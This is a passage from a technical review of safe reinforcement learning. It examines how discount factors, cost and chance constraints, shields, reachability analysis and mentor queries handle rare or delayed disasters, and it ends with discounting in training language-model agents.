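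By contrast, an undiscounted limit of 0.1% on the probability of ever reaching disaster requires the agent to take the precaution against the 1% chance, whether the disaster is ten steps away or a million. In the recurring-hazard example, the agent can spend at most ten steps of its whole deployment in the fast mode.

Tightening a discounted limit is a poor substitute. To exclude the 1% chance of disaster at step 1,000, d would have to be below 0.00000043, which would also force the agent to avoid a one-in-two-million chance of immediate disaster. A very large penalty causes the same problem.

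A better option is to discount costs less than rewards, which designers often do in practice, according to *ProSh* (2025). With a discount factor of 0.999 for costs, the 1% chance contributes 0.0037, which exceeds a limit of 0.001. But the paper notes that there may then be no optimal policy that depends only on the current state, because costs gain weight relative to rewards as time passes. If the reward discount is 0.99 and the cost discount 0.999, the weight of a cost relative to a reward is about 8,500 times as large at step 1,000 as at the start. The agent should therefore become more careful over time, which requires it to track how much time has passed.

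*SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero, arguing that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable in a safety-critical task. Costs are never negative, so an expected cost of zero means that the agent never enters an unsafe state. In theory, zero is the only limit for which the discount makes no difference.

In practice, a neural network would have to distinguish 0.00004 from zero to detect the certain disaster. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, observe that with a limit near zero, agents often either exceed the limit or fail to improve. Such a limit is a particular problem for the Lagrangian method, because the measured cost can never be below zero and so λ can only rise. If every policy carries some risk, no policy meets the limit.

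### Limiting the probability of ever reaching disaster

A joint chance constraint requires that

P(the states at steps 0, 1, …, N are all safe) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the tolerated probability of any violation in the whole run. Schmid and colleagues turn such a problem into an ordinary constrained MDP. Its state includes a record of whether the system has ever been unsafe, and the constraint looks at that record once, at the end, with no discount.

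An older approach uses Boole's inequality, which says that the probability of at least one violation is no greater than the sum of the probabilities at each step. Designers can therefore divide the total risk among the steps. A limit of 0.1% split equally over 50,000 steps allows each step a risk of two in 100 million. This is safe but often far too strict, because the sum can count the same accident repeatedly. If a vehicle leaves the road and stays off it for 100 steps, that accident is counted 100 times.

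*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) notes that recent reinforcement learning methods either use Boole's inequality or assume that no violation can happen after a known time. It describes solving the infinite-horizon problem without such conservative approximations as an open challenge. Sometimes that problem has no solution, because even the safest policy carries some risk at every step. If that risk is one in a billion per step, the total probability of disaster reaches a 0.1% limit in about a million steps, so designers have to specify how long the deployment will last.

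The word "chance" does not guarantee that the discount is gone. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses the form

P(c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ≤ d) ≥ 1 − δ.

With γ = 0.99 and d = 0.001, a policy that always ends in disaster at step 1,000 satisfies this constraint with probability 1, because the discounted cost of every run is about 0.00004.

Even without a discount, an agent can deliberately use the failures a constraint permits to improve its objective. Schmid and colleagues gave a robot 15 steps to reach a target without touching an obstacle. It had to succeed in at least 60% of runs and use as little movement as possible. Under the standard formulation, the robot often gave up near the start. In the simplest environment, failed runs used 0.96 units of movement on average and successful ones 16.38. Since 40% of runs could fail, the best way to save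 movement was to fail on purpose after moving very little.

When failure is irreversible, it makes little sense to count the movement a robot avoids by failing early as a saving. Schmid and colleagues therefore minimise the movement used in successful runs only. In an environment with scattered round obstacles, successful runs then used 7.04 units instead of 9.21. Failed runs used 4.10 instead of 0.73, because the robot now failed only while trying to get through. The change affects how the agent uses the tolerated failure rate but leaves the rate itself the same.

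Those figures come from an exact planning method on a grid. A reinforcement learning agent for the same problem used 9.31 units in successful runs, slightly more than the standard formulation needed.

Discounting errs in the other direction if the constraint sets a minimum probability of success. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires an agent to have at least probability p of reaching a goal without entering an unsafe state, and to do so at the lowest cost. Its discounted estimate multiplies this probability by γᵀ if success takes T steps. At γ = 0.99, a policy that always succeeds after 100 steps appears to succeed 37% of the time. The estimate is a valid lower bound, so the error makes the agent too cautious instead of too reckless.

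Pan and colleagues correct the estimate by dividing it by the average of γᵀ over successful runs. The result is more accurate but no longer a guaranteed bound. With p = 0.5, their agent reached the goal safely in 78% of runs in a navigation task and 89% in a simulated aircraft task. With the same amount of training, an earlier method designed for environments without randomness had success rates of 62% and 74%. In two robot tasks with random disturbances, the success rates were 80% and 94%.

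Stating the requirement as a goal works only for tasks that end. A power plant that has to run safely for decades never reaches such a goal, and a delivery robot that damages something to complete its delivery may cause harm long after it arrives.

### Many small violations or one disaster

A limit on expected cost has a second weakness, which would remain without discounting. Frequent minor violations count the same as one rare, enormous violation if their average cost is the same. All three policies below have an expected cost of 1 per run.

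| Policy | Expected cost | Chance of a cost above 5 | Average cost in the worst 1% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1 in every run | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% chance of a cost of 20 | 1 | 5% | 20 |
| 0.01% chance of a cost of 10,000 | 1 | 0.01% | 100 |

A chance constraint that allows a cost above 5 in at most 1% of runs excludes only the middle policy. It permits the last one because it limits how often the cost exceeds 5, not by how much. To exclude that policy, designers would have to lower the permitted probability below 0.01% or write a separate constraint for the disaster.

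A constraint on the CVaR of cost, the average cost over the worst runs, does take size into account. A limit of 10 on the last column excludes both risky policies. But estimating CVaR requires samples of those runs. If the costs are discounted, the constraint also allows the certain disaster at step 1,000, just as the expected-cost limit does.

Another approach, Sauté RL, keeps a running total of cost in the agent's state and aims to stay within the budget with probability 1. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the usual step-by-step methods cannot optimise this all-or-nothing criterion over an infinite discounted horizon. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, both Sauté RL and a constraint on CVaR made agents far too conservative when every step had a cost, and some rarely reached their goals.

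State-wise constraints apply a limit at every step instead of to the total. The simplest form is

E[cₜ | sₜ] ≤ ε for every t.

Zhang and colleagues consider a limit on total cost to be suitable for energy use, but a limit at each step to be indispensable for avoiding accidents. The per-step limit prevents an agent from saving up its allowance for one very dangerous moment. If a catastrophe has a cost of 1, however, a per-step limit of ε only caps the hazard, which is the chance of a catastrophe at each step. With ε = 0.0001, the chance of a catastrophe over 50,000 steps can still reach 99%.

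A check on immediate cost also misses actions that make a later disaster unavoidable. Zhang and colleagues therefore limit Q_c, the expected discounted cost from the current step on, in every state the agent visits. They show that a limit of ε × γᵀ keeps the expected cost at each of the next T steps at or below ε. They used a limit of 0.1 in six tasks, from balancing a pole to driving a car, and estimate that this limits the expected cost for at least 100 steps.

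In the delayed-disaster example, suppose the limit on Q_c is 0.001. If the agent skips the precaution, Q_c stays within the limit until 229 steps before the possible disaster, and by then the agent is already in an irrecoverable state. The policy breaks the constraint because it leads to states where Q_c is too high, but an algorithm that compares actions by their Q_c in the current state will not detect this while the agent can still take the precaution.

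Zhang and colleagues also report that methods which add the constraint to the training loss rarely produce policies with no violations, even after training has converged. The loss penalizes violations on average over sampled data, but it does not rule out any particular action when the agent runs.

### Limits on the average cost

*ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) argues that discounted costs lead agents to policies that are safe in the short term but not in the long term. Its algorithm, average-constrained policy optimisation (ACPO), maximises average reward per step while keeping average cost per step below a limit. It follows the steps of CPO, with two main differences. It estimates how much better or worse an action is than the long-run average instead of using discounted values, and when the policy is over the limit, the recovery step considers reward as well as cost.

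They tested it on four tasks. In Gather, a robot collects green balls and should avoid red ones. In Circle, it earns reward for moving round a circle and has to stay within a boundary. In the third task, an agent controls traffic lights in a three-by-three road network without keeping any light red for too long. In the fourth, it guides vehicles through a bottleneck without holding up other traffic. The discounted baselines, including CPO and its close variant PCPO, used γ = 0.999.

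In Gather with a simple point-shaped robot, ACPO earned 52.5% more average reward than CPO and 36.1% more than PCPO, without more violations. With a four-legged robot, the gains were 41.1% over CPO and 61.5% over PCPO. In the two traffic tasks, ACPO exceeded its cost limit more, though it still did better than the baselines. Agnihotri and colleagues also tried two algorithms without built-in constraints, adding the cost as a penalty. In three tasks, no penalty weight kept the cost within the limit. They chose this weight by hand and kept it fixed, so the comparison is weak evidence about Lagrangian methods that adjust λ during training.

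These results are good evidence that ACPO works well on costs that recur throughout a task. They are weaker evidence about long-term safety, because the test runs lasted 1,000 steps, the same as the effective horizon of the discounted baselines. A disaster after step 1,000 could not have affected the scores.

Like Zhang and Ross, Agnihotri and colleagues assume ergodicity, meaning the agent can eventually return to any state, so their guarantees don't cover irreversible disasters. The guarantees also weaken as recovery becomes slower. If a failure takes a million steps to repair on average, an agent that causes it only once in a million working steps spends half its time in the failed state, so a tiny change in its policy can greatly change its average cost.

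Without ergodicity, a limit on average cost has the same problem as average reward, because a cost that occurs only once does not change the long-run average. In the recurring-hazard example, a limit below 1 rules out the fast mode if the catastrophe adds a cost of 1 at every later step, but allows it if the catastrophe adds a cost of 1 only when it happens.

### Violations that shorten the horizon

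The stochastic decision horizons of Milosevic and colleagues have no budget that violations use up. Instead, violations lower the continuation probability α, which multiplies both the reward and γ. In their experiments, a step with cost c has

α = e^(−sc),

where s sets the strength of the effect. With s = 0.9, a cost of 1 reduces the value of the rest of the run to about 41%. The agent therefore loses more by a violation when it has more to look forward to.

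Milosevic and colleagues prove that the Lagrangian multiplier for their survival constraint has the same effect as a survival bonus. If the ordinary reward already includes a large enough constant, the agent can meet the constraint without adjusting a multiplier. Their simulated humanoids learned to walk this way, with limits on speed, joint torque and the force of each footstep.

The discount, however, is still there. If Sₜ is the probability that the process is still going after step t, the constraint applies to

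(1−γ) × (S₀ + γS₁ + γ²S₂ + …).

At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry 63% of the weight. If a policy is certain to end in disaster at step 1,000, the weighted survival probability is still 99.996%. The constraint is deliberately discounted so that it shares the reward's random horizon and a single Bellman update can handle both.

The exponential also limits how much the size of a disaster matters. With s = 0.9, a cost of 10 reduces the value of the future to about 0.01%, so a cost of 1,000 can hardly reduce it further. Milosevic and colleagues prove that the survival probability can stay the same while the expected total cost grows without limit. They say their method discourages dangerous actions but does not prohibit them, and they recommend other methods where designers need a guarantee.

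### What Safety Gymnasium can show

Safety Gymnasium is a widely used set of simulated robot tasks with standard cost signals for events such as moving too fast or entering a hazardous area. Milosevic and colleagues compared methods on eight of the tasks, with a limit of 25 on the average cost per episode and γ = 0.99 for the methods they configured themselves. The table gives the average reward and cost in four tasks after a million training steps. AS-SAC and VT-MPO are two versions of their method, and MPO is a standard algorithm.

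| Method | Half-Cheetah: reward, cost | Hopper: reward, cost | Car Button: reward, cost | Point Push: reward, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPO, no constraint | 8,654, 979 | 1,643, 410 | 26.0, 250 | 6.3, 36 |
| MPO, Lagrangian | 2,498, 48 | 1,269, 77 | 0.5, 62 | 2.4, 30 |
| CPO | 1,163, 18 | 1,115, 19 | −0.8, 41 | 0.4, 18 |
| WCSAC, limit on CVaR of cost | 1,824, 1.3 | 885, 0.0 | −1.3, 47 | −1.1, 47 |
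| AS-SAC | 2,608, 0.2 | 681, 3.5 | 0.1, 311 | −0.3, 81 |
| VT-MPO | 2,021, 1.6 | 1,293, 0.2 | 15.5, 303 | 1.8, 13 |

In the first two tasks, which have only a speed limit, most constrained methods keep costs well below 25. The Lagrangian agent does not, although its costs are far lower than without a constraint. In Car Button, where a car has to press buttons among hazards, no method meets the cost limit, and both versions of the new method have higher costs than the unconstrained agent.

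The strength s was also difficult to set in Car Button. Of five fixed strengths that Milosevic and colleagues tried with AS-SAC, only s = 0.1 kept the agent within the limit, and that agent earned no reward. Higher and lower strengths both led to more violations. Designers using this method may have to search for a good setting, much as they would for a penalty.

If an algorithm cannot keep a frequent, visible cost under a limit on such a benchmark, there is little reason to trust it with a rare one. Success is weaker evidence, because the tasks leave out most of what makes catastrophes hard to avoid. The cost of speeding arrives at once, so discounting barely matters. The simulation continues after a violation, so no violation is irreversible. Violations are also often frequent. In four of the eight tasks, the unconstrained MPO agent incurs hundreds of units of cost per episode, which gives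 a learning algorithm plenty of examples.

A one-in-10,000 chance per episode of a cost of 250,000 would have the same expected cost of 25. An agent trained for a million steps, in episodes of 1,000 steps, would have a 90% chance of never seeing that cost. If it didn't, it would measure a cost of zero and appear to satisfy the constraint.

The studies of probability limits don't fill this gap because the limits they test are so loose. Schmid and colleagues compared formulations with a permitted failure rate of 40%, and Pan and colleagues permitted 50%. The number of test runs also restricts what any such study can establish. Agnihotri and colleagues evaluated each policy on ten runs. Ten runs without a disaster would show only, with 95% confidence, that the probability of disaster is below 26% per run. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 such runs.

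## Safe exploration, shields and recoverable states

An agent can exceed a cost limit many times while learning to respect it. Safe exploration means avoiding catastrophes during learning, which is a different goal from ending up with a safe policy. A robot that falls 10,000 times in a simulator and then never falls again has a safe policy, but it did not explore safely. Unsafe exploration hardly matters in a simulator, but it matters a great deal if the agent learns in a working power station or keeps learning after deployment. Conversely, an outside component can keep the agent safe throughout training while the agent's own policy remains dangerous.

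### When one trial is fatal

Suppose an agent has to press one of two buttons that look identical, and one of them destroys it. If it knows nothing about the buttons, it has a 50% chance of being destroyed, whatever its discount factor or learning algorithm.

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, make the same point about learning in general, noting that an agent that starts with no knowledge cannot achieve zero violations. They measure total violation by adding up how far each visited state exceeds a safety threshold. Their algorithm treats every state as safe until it has evidence to the contrary. Its total violation grows roughly with √(ST), where S is the number of states and T the number of steps, so a hundred times as many steps means about ten times as much violation. They also prove that no algorithm can improve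 on this rate in general. If every unsafe state is clearly above the threshold, the total eventually stops growing, but it is still more than zero, so the agent must survive its first violation to keep learning.

According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), earlier guarantees for agents without outside help required that the agent know a strictly safe policy from the start, that the environment reset periodically, and that the agent observe its safety costs. Safe exploration needs a source of knowledge other than the agent's own fatal mistakes, such as a model of the environment, a backup policy or a person.

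### Recoverable and irrecoverable states

Thomas and colleagues illustrate irrecoverable states with two cars approaching a pedestrian. Neither has hit anyone yet, and one can still stop in time, but the other is so close and moving so fast that it will hit the pedestrian even if it brakes immediately.

For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 4 seconds and 40 metres to stop. If a pedestrian is 50 metres ahead, the state is recoverable. If the pedestrian is 30 metres ahead and the car cannot steer away, the state is irrecoverable, although the collision is still 2 seconds away under full braking. At ten decisions per second, the last chance to prevent the collision came more than 20 steps before it.

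Designers only have to specify which states count as violations. The dynamics of the environment then determine which states are irrecoverable, meaning that no sequence of actions from them avoids a violation.

This definition needs adjusting when actions have uncertain outcomes. Xiong and colleagues start with the set of unsafe states, add every state in which each available action has some chance of leading into that set, and repeat with the enlarged set. In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues propose a less strict definition, in which a state is irrecoverable at level p if even the safest policy has a probability of at least p of ever reaching a violation. Neither definition contains a discount factor, because whether the agent can avoid unsafe states does not depend on how much it values later rewards.

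### How a shield works

A shield replaces an agent's action when the action could lead to an unsafe or irrecoverable state. Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe a common version that relies on a backup policy, such as braking to a halt. At every step:

1. The learned policy proposes an action.
2. The shield uses a model to predict the next state.
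3. It simulates the backup policy from that state for N steps and checks whether the system safely reaches a state where it can remain, such as a standstill.
4. If it does, the agent carries out the proposed action. Otherwise, the shield substitutes a backup action.

Suppose the car is 41 metres from the pedestrian and the learned policy proposes holding its speed for another tenth of a second. That would leave 39 metres, one less than the car needs to stop, so the shield brakes now. The shield had already checked, one step earlier, that braking from this state would be safe. The car therefore always has a safe action if it starts in a recoverable state and the model is correct, even if the learned policy is untrained.

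However, the backup policy ignores the task. In one of Banerjee and colleagues' tasks, an agent had to pass through openings in two rotating walls. Whenever it tried to enter, the standard shield pushed it back out, and most agents never got past the first wall. Their shield plans five steps ahead to find a safe action that also makes progress. Across eight tasks with moving obstacles, it intervened 76% less often than the standard shield.

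Three algorithms without a shield, including CPO, had negative returns in all eight tasks. According to Banerjee and colleagues, the heavy penalties for violations taught these agents to avoid the goal as well as the obstacles. Two of the algorithms still averaged between 1.7 and 12.1 violations per episode.

The shield also helps the agent learn. When it blocks an action, the training algorithm records that action with a large penalty, although the agent never carried it out. A short-sighted agent can learn from this penalty because it comes immediately rather than when the crash would have happened.

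### Shields on the two examples

In the delayed-disaster example, skipping the precaution leads to a state where no later action can remove the 1% chance of disaster. A shield that permits at most a 0.1% chance of ever reaching disaster would therefore replace that choice with the precaution. The shield's check does not use γ, so the result is the same whether the agent's γ is 0.5 or 0.9999.

The check has to cover the delay before the disaster. A shield that simulates 500 steps and looks only for violations would approve skipping the precaution. Simulating all 1,000 steps once would miss the disaster 99% of the time, and it would take about 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The shield that Banerjee and colleagues describe is stricter because it requires the backup policy to reach a state known to stay safe. If the designers have identified those states correctly, the agent cannot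 reach one within 500 steps of skipping the precaution, so the shield would reject the action without simulating the disaster.

In the recurring-hazard example, a shield that forbids any chance of catastrophe would block the fast mode, however large the gain. This can be too cautious by the expected-loss standard, for example if the machine will soon be scrapped anyway.

A shield that tolerates a small risk has the opposite problem if it checks each action separately. Like a per-step cost limit, it limits the hazard at each step but not the total risk. Suppose it allows an action when the chance of catastrophe is below 0.1%, calculated as if the agent will use the safe mode from then on. Each fast step has a risk of only 0.01%, so the shield allows every one. To enforce a limit for the whole deployment, the shield must track the risk already taken.

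### Safety values with a discount

When designers cannot simulate the environment well enough, they can train a neural network, called a safety critic, to estimate the danger of each action from data. These estimates often use a separate discount factor, so even a shield that doesn't use the reward discount can give too little weight to distant dangers.

Thomas and colleagues compared their algorithm with several that use such critics, including Recovery RL, which hands control to a recovery policy when the estimated risk exceeds a threshold. For four simulated robots, they tried discount factors of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 for the critics and chose 0.5 or 0.6, with risk thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4. If the estimated risk of a violation that is sure to happen in k steps is the discount factor to the power k, the estimate would exceed the threshold only one to three steps before the violation.

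Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, identifies the recoverable states without any discount. It uses a safety signal ℓ(x), which is positive when state x is a violation and negative otherwise. The safety value V(x) is the highest value that ℓ will ever reach from x, and it satisfies

V(x) = max{ℓ(x), V(x′)},

where x′ is the next state. If V is positive, a violation is coming. To find out whether any policy can avoid it, one takes the action with the lowest V(x′) at each step.

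The standard way to solve this equation is to calculate V on a grid of states. A grid with 100 points per variable needs a million points for three variables and 10²⁰ for ten. Learning from samples avoids the grid, but without a discount the equation does not have a unique solution. A constant V above every possible value of ℓ also satisfies it, so an estimate that starts out too pessimistic may never improve.

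Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a discount:

V(x) = (1−γ)ℓ(x) + γ max{ℓ(x), V(x′)}.

Repeated updates now converge on a single solution, which approaches the undiscounted value as γ approaches 1. But for any fixed γ below 1, the sign can be wrong. Suppose ℓ is −1 until a certain collision d steps ahead, when it becomes +1. The equation then gives

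V = 2γᵈ − 1.

At γ = 0.99, this is negative when d is 69 or more, so a state 69 steps from a certain collision looks safe. The value reveals a certain disaster 1,000 steps away only if γ is above about 0.9993.

Designers usually start with a low γ and raise it towards 1 during training. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised it from 0.9 to 0.99 while training a network to predict falls and collisions of a simulated humanoid robot. In three tasks, the network classified as safe between 49% and 60% of the states that led to a violation.

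The researchers mainly blame the one-step updates, which pass information about a violation back only one step at a time. Their own method takes the highest safety signal over a random number of steps, 100 on average, and sometimes also uses the network's estimate for the state reached at the end. It missed 0.2% to 6.5% of the dangerous states. On a real humanoid robot, where the sensor readings were noisier, it missed 20% and 31% in two tasks, while the one-step method missed 45% and 72%.

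Slow updates are a plausible explanation, since training lasted only 2,000 updates. The paper also cites as evidence a one-step version of the new method, described as having no discount, that did about as badly. However, that version ignores the next state's estimate with a small probability. If that probability was 1%, the paper's default, the average update is identical to that of Fisac and colleagues at γ = 0.99. The comparison therefore does not rule out discounting as a contributing cause.

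Other discounted values always have the right sign. In *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026) multiply the safety signal itself by the discount. In the notation used here, the value is the highest γᵗℓ(xₜ) over all future steps t. Discounting can't make a positive number negative, so a future violation always gives a positive value. They prove that repeated updates converge on this value when each action has only one possible outcome.

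The remaining difficulty is precision, as with a cost limit of zero. At γ = 0.99, a disaster that is certain to happen 1,000 steps from now has almost the same value as a future with no violations.

Learned safety values also need examples of danger. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that these values take many samples to estimate and are prone to being forgotten, which makes it hard to guarantee safety while the agent is still learning.

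### A learned backup with a proven guarantee

Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, use a discounted value to train a backup policy, but their safety guarantee does not depend on how accurate that value is. They begin with a small set of states around an equilibrium, such as driving straight along the middle of a lane, where a simple controller provably keeps the system safe. A reinforcement learning agent then learns to reach this set from as many other states as possible. Its safe-arrival value is

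βᴺ if it arrives safely after N steps, and 0 if it never does,

where β is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Yun and colleagues prove that in a deterministic system, the best achievable value is positive exactly when safe arrival is possible, for any β. Among successful policies, the fastest has the highest value. Discounting therefore affects only how the agent ranks successful policies, and never ranks a failure above a success.

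The result depends on outcomes being deterministic. When they are random, a policy's value is an average over possible outcomes, so a fast, risky policy can have a higher value than a slow, safe one, as in the earlier comparison of rash and careful policies.

In the second phase, the agent learns the actual task. Before each action, the system simulates the backup policy and changes the action only as much as needed to keep a safe return possible. A badly trained backup policy shrinks the set of permitted states but does not make the system unsafe, because the simulation shows where the backup fails.

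They tested the method on a simulated vehicle that had to stay in its lane and on a quadrotor, a small drone with four propellers, that had to fly a vertical loop under a ceiling. In both tasks, they deliberately chose a target path that left the safe area. The table gives the share of each method's 10,000 runs that had no violation, and the typical distance from the path.

| Method | Vehicle: safe runs | Vehicle: distance | Quadrotor: safe runs | Quadrotor: distance |
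|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small penalty | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Large penalty | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Lagrangian | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| CPO | 64.2% | 2.51 m | 70.0% | 10.62 m |
| Standard shield | 97.8% | 0.68 m | 100% | 1.99 m |
| New method, hand-designed backup | 100% | 0.97 m | 100% | 1.34 m |
| New method, learned backup | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

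The proof gives a much stronger guarantee than these test runs, but only if the model is correct. The proof requires a deterministic model of the dynamics or a differentiable simulator, and Yun and colleagues have not yet tested the method on a real robot.

The agent learned to fly the quadrotor well with the safety layer in place, but it did not learn to fly safely without it. Removing the layer after training reduced the share of safe runs to zero.

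### Looking ten steps ahead

Thomas and colleagues' algorithm, Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization, learns a model during training rather than assuming a correct one. After each episode, it refits several neural networks that predict the next state and recalculates the penalty for violations from the rewards observed so far, using the bound described earlier. It then simulates 10 steps from states the agent has already visited and trains the policy on a mixture of 10% real and 90% simulated experience.

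They tested it with γ = 0.99 on four simulated robots: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah", a four-legged "ant" and a humanoid. A violation was a fall or, for the cheetah, its head touching the ground. They removed the usual survival bonus so that it wouldn't make the agents careful. They plotted return against the total number of violations, averaged over five training runs. Compared with the algorithms that don't learn a model, theirs earned a similar or better return with "a fraction of the violations". The same algorithm without a penalty learned about as fast but had more violations.

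This reduces violations during training but doesn't eliminate them. The algorithm collects its first data with random actions, and it can't predict a fall until it has learned the model. The proof of safety assumes that the true next state is always among those the model predicts, and that the agent plans for the worst of them. In practice, Thomas and colleagues used the average prediction, because planning for the worst seemed to make the agents too cautious to explore.

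They also assume that a violation follows within a fixed number of steps once a state is irrecoverable. That is reasonable for a falling robot or a braking car, whose stopping time limits how far ahead it has to look, but not for the delayed disaster. Suppose rewards are between 0 and 1 and the penalty is calculated for a delay of 10 steps. A certain disaster after 1,000 steps would then reduce the return by only about 0.005, even if it ended all later reward. The 10-step simulations would not include the disaster either.

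### Asking for help

An agent can also avoid a fatal mistake with help from someone who knows better. In the experiments by Saunders and colleagues, a human watched every action and blocked the dangerous ones. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) instead has the agent ask a mentor when a situation is unlike any it has experienced. The paper proves that, under standard assumptions, such an agent performs nearly as well as the mentor and asks less and less often, even when some mistakes are irreversible. The proof also requires that what the agent learned in one situation applies to similar ones.

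*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* proves that the total chance of catastrophe goes to zero. Earlier results implied this only for the average chance per step, which can be tiny even when catastrophe is almost certain. For example, if the chance of catastrophe at step t is 1/t from the second step onwards, the average over a million steps is about 0.0013%, but the chance of surviving them all is one in a million.

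An agent without a mentor may still be able to do nothing. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Plaut (2025) studies an agent that can either follow a given policy or abstain for a reward of zero. He proves that if every situation is very different from what the agent knows, it has no safe way to find out where acting would be beneficial.

Recognising an unfamiliar situation is difficult. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) trained agents that earned a reward of 1 for identifying a handwritten digit, or 0.25 for choosing a "help" action. They then showed the agents pictures of clothing, and an agent with a single neural network asked for help less than 2% of the time.

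A more cautious agent used many networks, drew 20 at random and optimised its choice for the worst of them. When it considered one picture at a time, it asked for help with 89% of pictures of clothing and 68% of handwritten letters, but only 2% of new digits. When it had to find a policy for all the pictures at once, it asked for help with 29% of the clothing. The discount factor in this task was zero, so the caution came entirely from uncertainty about the reward.

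A mentor can make up for an agent's short horizon. In the delayed-disaster example, an agent that copies a far-sighted mentor would take the precaution without estimating its value. But an agent that asks the mentor only about unfamiliar situations might not ask at all, because it may have already skipped the precaution in many runs without seeing the disaster, which would make the choice look familiar.

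### Unforeseen and slow disasters

A shield needs a list of unsafe states, a model that predicts how the agent could reach them and a backup policy that avoids them. If any of these is wrong, the shield may allow a fatal action. Mohammedalamen and colleagues argue that designers generally cannot list every hazard of a realistic task in advance. A shield that protects a drilling robot from collisions will not stop it from causing a leak unless its designers also listed leaks as unsafe. An agent that asks for help does not need a complete list, but its mentor has to recognise the danger.

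Slow disasters are harder to predict because a model's errors can build up over many steps. If the error grows by 1% per step, it is about 10% larger after 10 steps but about 21,000 times as large after 1,000. A backup policy that quickly reaches a permanently safe state makes such long predictions unnecessary, if the designers are right that the state is permanently safe.

Suppose a delivery robot's backup policy is to stop and wait, and its model includes only positions and speeds. In this model, a stationary robot is safe forever. If the robot's battery is slowly overheating, the shield will approve every step until a fire starts, and simulating further ahead with the same model would not reveal the danger.

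## Language-model agents and the argument for short horizons

AI companies use reinforcement learning to train language models that write code, search the web and operate other software. These agents can delete files or send messages, so the effects of a mistake can outlast the task. Training usually scores only the finished task. Damage that the score leaves out doesn't affect training, whatever the discount factor.

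### Discounting per token and per turn

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the usual formulation, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each new token is an action. An agent's work also divides into turns, in which the model writes a response, often hundreds of tokens long, and the environment replies, for example with the output of a command. Designers can apply γ per token, per turn or both. If a turn takes 500 tokens, a γ of 0.999 per token reduces the weight of a reward 20 turns away to 0.0045%, while the same γ per turn reduces it only to 98%.

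The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds that nearly all training frameworks for language models set the per-token γ to 1. In *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a typical example, the model earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports allowing up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and later 65,536. With γ = 0.99, a reward at token 32,768 would have a weight of about 10⁻¹⁴³ at the first token. *Fibration Policy Optimization* (2026) rejects a γ below 1 because it would suppress the signal that training is meant to optimise.

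DeepSeek used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which has no discount. It samples several answers to the same question and gives every token in an answer the same credit, based on how that answer's score compares with the others in the group.

Training can still neglect distant outcomes when γ = 1. Algorithms such as PPO have a second setting, λ, which controls how far back an unexpected outcome changes the credit given to earlier tokens. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows that this effect is multiplied by λ for every token the model wrote in between, even across turns. At λ = 0.95, only 0.6% remains after 100 tokens. Unlike γ, λ does not change the objective. Accurate value estimates would make up for the lost credit, but estimates for rare disasters are seldom accurate. Hu and colleagues also set λ to 1, as did the Logic-RL project, according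 to *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

Discount factors below 1 are more common per turn than per token. *VETTA* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 1 per token and 0.95 per turn, which gives an effective horizon of 20 turns. Its agents carry out household instructions or shop on a simulated website. To train *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), a web research agent that takes 23 steps on average, Moonshot AI multiplies the reward for each step of a correct run by γ once for every step remaining. The company does not report the value of γ, but says the discount is meant to encourage shorter searches.

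Discounting shortens an agent's work. In *GEM* (2025), a model guessed a number between 1 and 50 and was told after each guess whether the target was higher or lower. With a lower γ, it used fewer turns, approaching the roughly 5.6 that binary search needs. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that a lower γ reliably shortened answers to mathematics problems but could make them less accurate. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025), a lower γ on the reward for correct answers made a model quickly abandon approaches that did not seem to lead directly to a solution.

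The evidence that discounting also improves results is thin. Ding, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization*, trained a model to solve mathematics problems with code in at most three turns. Its average score on two benchmarks was 46.9% with γ = 0.9 per turn and 46.2% with γ = 1. But the γ = 1 scores are identical to those of a model trained with neither discounting nor the researchers' extra rewards for partly correct code, so the comparison seems to change both the discounting and the extra rewards. When neither model had the extra rewards, discounting lowered the average from 46.2% to 45.3%.

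Discounting each turn also discourages an agent from taking precautions that use up a turn. By the earlier rule for pauses, an agent with γ = 0.95 uses a turn for a check, such as a trial run of a command, only if the check removes more than a 5% chance of failure. With γ = 1, any reduction in that chance justifies the extra turn, unless the agent may run out of turns.

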